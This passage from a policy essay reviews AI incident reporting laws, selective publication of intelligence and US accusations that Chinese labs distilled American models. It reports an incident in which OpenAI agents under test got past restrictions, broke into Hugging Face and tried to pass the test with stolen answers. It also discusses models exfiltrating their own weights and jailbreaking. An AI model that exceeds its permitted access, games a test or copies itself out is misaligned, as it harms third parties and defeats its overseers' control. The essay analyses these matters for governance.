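From 1 January 2027 the Office must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law forbids releasing. For a theft, these exclusions could remove nearly everything except the fact that it occurred, and the need for anonymity might remove that too. LawAI wrote that in January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers under the law were OpenAI and xAI. More have probably crossed the threshold since, but the group is so small that if the report recorded one theft of model weights, journalists would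 soon contact every developer that could be the victim.

The state might also hear of a theft from employees. A separate chapter of the same law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. That chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including the theft of weights that causes damage to, or loss of, property. But the broader definition only helps determine which employees are protected, probably including some security staff, and doesn't require the company to report anything. To be protected, an employee who disclosed a theft that had not yet hurt anyone would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

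### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is to issue annual reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the final version adopts California's definition instead of one tied to much larger harms (death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage). But the change weakened the rule on theft. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 named the theft of model weights and required only evidence that it had increased the risk of harm on that scale, so a developer might have had to report a theft before anyone was harmed.

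Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same way, so if a model is stolen and no one is injured, the developer doesn't have to report it under the theft clause in any of the three states. Arnold and Llerena say the existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They also object that some state laws restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of their own internal AI use, and they worry that important findings will stay within an Illinois agency.

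The European rules are stricter about theft. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms, such as damage to property. The Code expressly counts the exfiltration of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, whether a thief takes them or the model copies them out itself.

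| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| When stolen weights count | When death or bodily injury results | When the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 5 days for a first report |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, any internal use | Chain of events, harm, response and root cause, with later updates |
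| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Later publication | Anonymised annual totals | No duty to publish individual reports |

The European reporting duty also has weak points. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, so a signatory might argue that the law doesn't cover a model theft that has not yet harmed anyone. The Code's separate deadline for reporting exfiltration counts against that argument. The Act also regulates models that companies place on the European market, so companies could dispute whether it covers a model stolen before release.

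Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's recent Digital Omnibus sends reports from one class of providers directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, without changing the deadlines. The survey, which excludes American and Chinese rules, found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report, two of which originate in the EU.

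Nearly all these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't look for thefts has nothing to report. Governments also disagree about how much a company should find out before reporting an incident. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that some want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*). OpenAI supported reporting rules but did not commit to a deadline. The Code's approach seems sensible: a brief first report, then updates, and a final report once the company has resolved the incident.

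### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face

Arnold and Llerena tested the state laws against the July 2026 attack. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm that the attack didn't cause. The fourth, deception by the model, has three elements, and a developer must report it only if all three are present.

The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions and tried to complete their test with stolen answers, but they may have just been trying every available means of solving the task. The public accounts in July did not show whether they had attempted to hide their actions. The second element is that this happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think this was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing the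 agents' skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The last element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. The attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far less than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Agents that can break into a company unprompted could one day break into a hospital, but nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and the legislators can't have meant every improvement to count.

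Arnold and Llerena conclude only that the laws arguably did not apply. Their better objection is that the test is circular, because officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk has grown, until they have the facts that a report would supply. A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies can decide that it doesn't, and nobody outside will know that it was unsure.

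They propose that lawmakers require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. Companies would also report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. The narrower definitions would still apply to more burdensome disclosures. An agency could refine the rules and investigate serious cases. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and explain later, and less urgent matters could wait for periodic reports.

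A duty to report whatever is "unexpected" would be hard to apply, since surprising results are routine in AI research and companies would draw the line in different places. A duty to report theft would be much easier to apply, because a developer that has established that an outsider copied its weights would know it must report without having to decide what counts as deception or catastrophe. A legislature that doubted the rest of the proposal could still adopt this part by deleting a few words about injury.

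GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has also published a paper on improving incident reporting regimes for frontier AI. According to Hoefer's summary, it recommends extending them to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. In espionage, a near-miss might be a contractor who turned down a bribe and told his employer. A rule limited to completed thefts would not require the company to report this.

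### Federal guidance and the bills in Congress

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, according to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. But a task force can't create a legal duty on its own, and Congress had passed no law to support the demand by early December.

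The guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October is also voluntary, but much more detailed. Under the guidance, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Operators should meet their legal obligations, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the National Security Agency. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it entered. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the final practice is to share details with the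 public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The guidance offers little on espionage. A spy who copies a model's weights causes an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which the new voluntary channels were not built for. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside server without instruction would be a control incident, and the agencies single out copying weights as something to restrict. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga complains that the document addresses the laboratories and largely ignores the organisations their agents break into. That criticism is fair to the document's intended audience and monitoring advice, although the agencies do ask operators to notify victims.

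In Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to closing the gap for theft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* repeats California's clause on model weights but omits the condition of death or injury, so unauthorised access alone would count. It also drops that condition for loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* (2026) reports that the responsible under secretary would have to open a confidential reporting channel within 180 days, and that developers' assessment reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The government could also act on what it learned. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent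 catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one.

The main dispute over the bill is about the state laws it would replace. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would replace only state laws weaker than the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the revision would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not signed on to the revision.

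Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. But this bill also has a gap, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains, because it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face a few days earlier, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

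Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The evaluators' duty is useful because it doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to report. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, and only a federal judge could halt a model, at the department's request. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so its proposed limits on the government are worth reading with some care.

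None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably makes Trahan's version more likely to pass, but she had not published its full text by late November.

### Whether anyone acts on the reports

Authorities can receive a confidential report and fail to act on it. LawAI observes that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. The Office also needs specialists who can judge what a report means. If someone has copied a model, an emergency official may have only a three-sentence statement from which to work out what the model can do and who might want it.

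Arnold and Llerena think reporting is worthwhile only if the information reaches people who can use it. They want states to share reports with governors, legislators and above all the federal government, which has the authority and expertise to deal with foreign spies. They would also let officials warn vulnerable companies. They note that the EU's AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so the AI Office could warn the US government about a theft that an American state law would not have revealed.

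CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. The agency would help with control incidents that researchers can analyse and learn from. In espionage cases, it could duplicate the work of counterintelligence agencies, which already investigate foreign spies and would be reluctant to share their sources with it.

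Some governments want to pool reports across borders. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot in which countries would agree on common incident categories and then work out how to exchange information securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he wanted the pilot to include serious failures and near-misses that existing laws may not cover. Such a pilot would probably work better for malfunctions than for theft, because countries reporting a theft would have to trust that no other participant was responsible for it.

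The charge that agencies ignore reports is hard to assess for AI because the laws are so new. California's first annual report may give some idea of how many incidents the Office has reviewed, but the statute doesn't require the Office to say what it did about them. A legislature could easily require the agency to publish how many warnings it issued, how many reports it passed on and how long it took. Those figures would let outsiders judge whether confidential reporting achieves anything, without revealing anything about a particular theft.

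### Whether a report becomes evidence against the company

Hoefer notes that a frank report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case against the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that firms and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that investigators' findings are kept secret so that they can't be used as proof of negligence. The National Law Review observes that the October guidance does not address legal privilege, and advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sound advice for the company, but it encourages the caution that confidential reporting is supposed to overcome.

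Legal privilege doesn't always keep an incident report confidential. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, customers sued and asked for the security firm Mandiant's report on the breach. The bank argued that the report was privileged because its lawyers had commissioned it for the litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, finding that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without the litigation. The bank had given copies to four regulators and about fifty employees. An AI developer's lawyers could conclude that the company should write down less about its incidents and share it with fewer people.

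SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors can't use that law to get them. But SB 53 doesn't grant immunity to companies that report, and it doesn't bar litigants from using the reports in court.

Aviation regulators combine a duty to report with protection for the person who reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites a 2014 EU regulation that requires reports of certain events, invites voluntary reports of others, removes identifying details and protects people from punishment for honest mistakes. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*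 (2026) adds that international aviation rules apply a no-blame principle to the investigation of near-misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests similarly offering AI firms that voluntarily report near-misses liability protection or credit with regulators for good faith.

The comparison with NASA's system is weaker when the reporter is one of a handful of large companies, because such a company is easier to identify than one pilot among thousands. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes replacing narrative accounts with standard categories broad enough that each covers several reports, but no category of weight theft is likely to hold more than one or two. The agency receiving the reports could still keep the developer's identity from the public by publishing nothing for several years, but everyone outside government would be uninformed in the meantime.

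Immunity would also do harm if it were too broad. A developer that had ignored repeated warnings about a contractor could file a report and escape liability to the customers whose data the thief took along with the model. American law on aircraft accidents avoids this problem. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages, but the families of the dead can still question witnesses and examine maintenance records. A similar rule for AI would let harmed customers demand the developer's logs while keeping its confidential report out of court.

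## Publishing selected intelligence to influence others

A government may learn of a theft from a confidential report or from its own spies. Some officials would publish such a finding whenever doing so serves a purpose, such as warning companies that face the same thief, persuading an ally to tighten its export controls, justifying their own controls at home, or showing a rival that someone is watching. On this view, the public has no general claim to the finding, and officials release it because they want someone to act on it.

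Under Executive Order 13526, US information that still meets the requirements for classification is presumed to need protection, but an agency head or senior official may declassify it in exceptional cases, when the public interest in disclosure outweighs that need. Officials can often avoid this decision by rewriting the finding so that it no longer needs protection.

### How officials release part of a secret

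The simplest technique is to restate the finding without its source. Intelligence agencies write many reports with a "tearline" across the page and a less detailed version below it for a wider group of readers. In the example of the copied model, known both from an informant in the foreign laboratory and from the American company's logs, the full report might describe a meeting on 3 March at which the laboratory's director boasted that the copy had saved a year. The version below the line might read only that the laboratory obtained the model by early spring and has gained from it. Making the date vague matters as much as leaving out the informant, because the laboratory's security staff can look up who attended a meeting on 3 March.

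Another technique is to find open evidence for the same point. Analysts use the secret report to work out where to look, then search for a customs record, a commercial satellite photograph or a court file that leads to the same conclusion. Here the company's own logs would be enough, and officials could publish them without hinting that an informant exists. Readers can check this evidence, so it persuades them best, but it often supports a weaker claim. The logs show that somebody copied the model through the contractor's login, but not who is running it now.

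Officials can also release a judgment without the evidence behind it, such as "We assess with high confidence that the laboratory has the model." American analysts use "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence to describe how good their evidence is, so readers learn how sure the analysts are but not why. Such a statement reveals little beyond the fact that the agency has some way of knowing, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who distrusts the agency.

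Most releases mix these techniques, but an adversary can still compare releases over time. If announcements about a laboratory stop in the same month that one of its engineers resigns, its security staff may suspect that the engineer was the source.

### The Farewell documents and the Soviet technology papers

In early 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB directorate that stole Western science and technology, began passing documents from the directorate to French counterintelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He handed over about 4,000 within a year. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents showed how the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) gathered requests from the weapons ministries, sent them to the spies and recorded what the results were worth.

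Reagan's officials wanted European governments to sell less advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and they needed evidence they could show in public. In April 1982 they released a white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*. It mostly contained general statements and cases with a public record, such as the Soviet Union's open purchase of American machines for grinding tiny ball bearings, which it used to improve its missiles. A second paper, in September 1985, was far more specific. It described the VPK's collection programme and repeated a Soviet estimate that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved the country's aviation and radar industries five years of work and 35 million roubles.

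Customs files don't contain figures like that, so anyone in Moscow who read it would have known that the Americans had seen internal records. Officials held back the documents, the name of the man who supplied them, and a CIA scheme to feed flawed parts and designs to Soviet buyers. Gus Weiss, a White House official involved in the scheme, described it in a CIA journal in 1996. The second paper clearly drew on Farewell, but it is harder to establish whether the first did, because its claims were broad enough to have come from elsewhere.

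The white papers probably didn't cause Vetrov's death. He had been in prison since February 1982 for stabbing his mistress and killing a man who came upon them. The KGB discovered his spying while he was there, and the Soviet authorities executed him in January 1985, eight months before the detailed paper appeared. The French took a larger risk in April 1983, when they expelled 47 Soviet officials and reportedly showed a Soviet diplomat a copy of a VPK document to justify it. Accounts differ on whether that helped the KGB identify him. Showing a copy of a document endangers an informant more than restating its findings, because the document's owners know which offices received it.

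### The 2014 indictment of Chinese officers

Criminal charges are a stricter way to publish intelligence, because prosecutors are supposed to charge only what they expect to prove with evidence a court can see. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced an indictment of five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese military hacking unit in Shanghai. Prosecutors accused them of breaking into five companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries, and into the United Steelworkers union.

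The department published the officers' names, photographs and online aliases, with dated accounts of what they took. In 2010, according to the indictment, one of them stole designs for the pipes in a Westinghouse nuclear plant while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. In 2012 another stole cost figures and lawyers' correspondence from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld while it was pursuing a trade case against Chinese competitors. Prosecutors did not name the state-owned firms that stood to gain or fully explain how investigators had connected keystrokes to individual officers.

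Part of the evidence was already public. In February 2013, the security firm Mandiant had published a long report on the same unit, including the location of its building and one of the aliases in the indictment. Readers could compare the report with the charges, and its publication made the charges less risky to bring. The risk was mostly to technical sources, because hackers can abandon servers once they learn that investigators have been watching them, but Mandiant's report had already given the unit fifteen months' notice.

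China's government said the Americans had fabricated the charges, and it withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the five officers has stood trial, so no defence lawyer has tested the evidence. The grand jury that approved the indictment heard only the prosecution's side and needed to find only probable cause. An indictment that never reaches trial therefore remains an accusation, however detailed and carefully prepared. The year after the indictment, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies for commercial advantage, though how much the charges contributed to that is disputed.

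### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In late 2021 American officials had intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and they released an unusual amount of it. On 3 December the *Washington Post* reported that, according to an American intelligence document, Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. On 22 January 2022 the British government named a Ukrainian politician who it said Moscow was considering as leader of a puppet government. On 3 February American officials said Russia planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war.

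The releases were meant to unite allies, discredit Russia's pretexts in advance and, if possible, deter the invasion. Anybody could check the claim about troops against photographs of the camps sold by commercial satellite companies, but nobody outside government could check the claim about the film. When an Associated Press reporter asked for proof, the State Department's spokesman replied in effect that the statement itself was the declassified information.

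Officials did not reveal how they knew of Russia's plans, but each accurate detail showed Moscow that its plans were leaking and gave its investigators a lead. It is not publicly known whether any source suffered, and the governments concerned would have strong reasons to hide it.

Russia invaded on 24 February. The main warning was right, and the French and German services had been wrong to doubt it. This greatly improved the method's reputation, perhaps too much. The film never appeared. The warning may have spoiled the plan, Russia may have dropped it for other reasons, or the report may have been mistaken. In April NBC News reported that officials had admitted releasing some weaker intelligence as a deterrent, including a suggestion that Russia might use chemical weapons.

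The public can see within weeks whether a prediction of war was right. It can rarely check an accusation of technology theft this way. The AI disclosures of 2026 concern events that had already happened on private computers.

### The developers' accusations of distillation

The developers made their accusations first. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month, OpenAI and Google also disclosed attempts to extract their models' capabilities.

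Like a government declassifying intelligence, Anthropic had to prove its case without teaching future distillers how to hide. It reported over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence" based on internet addresses, the data attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It wrote that the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's post includes an approximation of a typical prompt, but no logs, account records or names of the researchers.

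Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing in order "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, who were better placed to test the claims against their own records. None of the accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

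Anthropic also used the post to promote American controls on chip exports, which it has long supported. It argued that people had misread the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress as a sign that the controls were failing, when much of that progress depended on copying American models. The argument may be correct, but it depends on how much the copying contributed, which a count of exchanges doesn't show.

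### The White House statements of April and July

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the same subject. PC Gamer quotes its central claim, that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. According to the memorandum, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) to expose proprietary information.

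Kratsios released a judgment without the evidence behind it. His phrase "information indicating" could refer to an intercepted message or to Anthropic's blog post. He promised to tell the companies more than he told the public. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes a commitment to tell American developers which tactics foreign actors used and who was involved.

According to Just Security, the State Department also reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused, and sent Beijing a formal message. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander" and, according to TechRadar, said that China respects intellectual property. Trump was due to visit Beijing within weeks, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*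 (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate the trip. That risk makes it somewhat less likely that officials timed the accusation for diplomatic convenience, though they might have wanted something to bargain with.

In July the administration made a narrower charge, that Moonshot had used distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios distinguishing legitimate distillation, which he called vital to open innovation, from covert distillation on an industrial scale. He needed the distinction because American companies routinely distill models. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, had told a Senate hearing in April that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics distill other companies' models for research. Evidence that a model learned from another model's answers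 is therefore not enough to support the accusation, which also depends on how the Chinese companies got access.

### The September advisory

On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI released the fullest official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and marked the document for sharing without restriction. According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

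The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used and, for several companies, the abilities it wanted to copy. They say the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers that strip out information about the user, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They do not explain how they know this. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account numbers, traffic records or descriptions of the evidence, and their only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report.

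Some of the dates that readers can check are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they correctly say that R1 was released in early 2025. But the twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek kept updating both its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so distilling it need not have involved unauthorised access. Although these slips don't show that the companies are innocent, they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, which matters when readers have to take the rest on trust.

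The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Just Security had pointed out in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory, and the advisory doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny share by volume. That share could understate their importance, because the last stages of training use much less text and depend heavily on its quality. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, although it may have relied more on other providers.

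The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are right that the figure understates the full cost, but DeepSeek's public report already said that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

It is also unclear how many independent bodies of evidence support the accusations. If the agencies relied on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had told them, then the blog post, the memorandum and the advisory largely repeat one set of observations. A few details suggest that the agencies may also have had other sources. They write that the accused companies have systems for testing whether a provider has tampered with its answers, and that teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. An American provider could guess these details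 from its traffic, but they are easier to see from inside the accused companies. If they did come from an informant or an intercept, those companies' security staff will have inferred that too.

The advisory is much stronger as a warning than as an accusation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation, such as accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies also suggest responses, including sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. A provider can check for these signs in its own logs without having to believe anything about DeepSeek. A foreign minister whom American diplomats ask to act against DeepSeek has no such logs and must decide whether to trust the agencies.

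### How China answered

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The spokesperson also said that American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, accused Washington of using its security agencies to help private companies compete, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry complained of "unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the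 AP's questions.

Most of the ministry's answer defends a technique that the Americans had already called legitimate. It barely addresses false accounts or disguised traffic. China's strongest point is that the agencies "provided no evidence", as Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* put it. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has its own reasons for saying so, but an accused company would struggle to refute a charge that gives no accounts, dates of access or transcripts. It would also struggle to prove its innocence without opening its training data to inspection, and none of the reports mentions a company offering to do so.

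In a later threat report, Anthropic said it had disrupted further attacks from seven China-based laboratories since February, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. This broadly agrees with the advisory, but it comes from the company that had already made the most detailed accusations.

### The objection that officials choose what suits them

Critics object that officials release what helps their policy and keep the rest secret. The published statements may all be true but together give a false impression, and only the officials can tell. A serious American example is the white paper on Iraqi weapons that the CIA published in October 2002, a few months before the war, based on a secret estimate from the same month. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped phrases such as "we judge", which marked conclusions as opinions, and had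 left out the Air Force's doubts about whether Iraq was building drones to deliver biological weapons. As a result, readers took disputed judgments for established facts.

A milder form of the same complaint applies to the distillation disclosures. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies exploited. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. OpenAI and Musk are opponents in court, and nobody has alleged that xAI used thousands of false accounts. Still, readers can't judge from an advisory limited to companies based in China how unusual those companies' conduct is. The timing also raises suspicion, because the agencies published a few weeks before planned talks between Trump and Xi, while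 Congress was considering sanctions for distillation.

Defenders of selective release answer that a finding can be true even if it was published to influence people. Google was in a dispute with Beijing when it announced an intrusion in 2010, and the intrusion was real. They also argue that if officials could publish only complete files, they would publish almost nothing, and Russia's account of events in Ukraine would have met less resistance in February 2022. Governments that mislead people also lose credibility. Memories of Iraq were one reason so many people doubted the warnings about Ukraine.

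This is a good argument against the view that officials should never release part of a secret. It gives less help to someone deciding whether to believe a particular release, because the penalty for misleading people comes years later and often falls on other officials. Some constraint on what officials can choose to publish, or when, would help that reader.

A fixed timetable is one way to stop officials from waiting for a convenient time to publish. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April, would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks. The executive branch would have to report to Congress 30 days later, update the report every year for three years and keep a public list of attackers. Just Security supports the bill partly because the evidence behind sanctions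 is often classified, and regular findings would give outsiders a record to examine. Officials could still choose what to include, and the list would leave out any American attackers because it covers only foreign ones.

A better safeguard is to have independent experts review the secret evidence. In 1982, while the Reagan administration was citing stolen technology as a reason to restrict scientific exchanges, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, received classified briefings on the losses. The panel agreed that the losses were serious but found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little to them, which undercut the case officials were making for restrictions. A similar panel could review any intelligence behind the distillation advisory and report whether the six companies belong on the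 list, how much the copying helped them, and whether the government has any evidence beyond what the developers supplied.

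## How AI secrets differ from nuclear and conventional military secrets

Officials who decide what to publish about a stolen model will mostly apply habits they learned from protecting weapons secrets. The government usually owns those secrets and can revoke the clearances of the people who know them. But a frontier model belongs to a company, and many of the people who know how it works have signed nothing stricter than an employment contract. Some of the rules for weapons secrets, which are strictest for nuclear weapons, still fit AI, but others don't.

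### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power is "Restricted Data". Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that this information is "born classified", meaning that no official has to classify it and the government can change its status only by declassifying it. The Act also covers private work. A physicist with no government contract who designed a bomb at home could break the law by showing the design to a colleague, and she might not be allowed to keep her own notes.

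The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators could not find a workable line between the two. That winter the public also learned that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States, which strengthened the case for controlling both. Announcing the theft of an AI model is likely to prompt similar demands for more secrecy.

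The government has rarely needed a court to enforce the Act against private parties, because most of them comply when asked. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 2001, the Department of Energy used the Act to classify parts of SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), it was the first such use in more than twenty years. A 1998 regulation required the department to publish a notice of the decision, so anybody could learn that the secret existed and what it concerned.

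### The line that the Smyth Report drew

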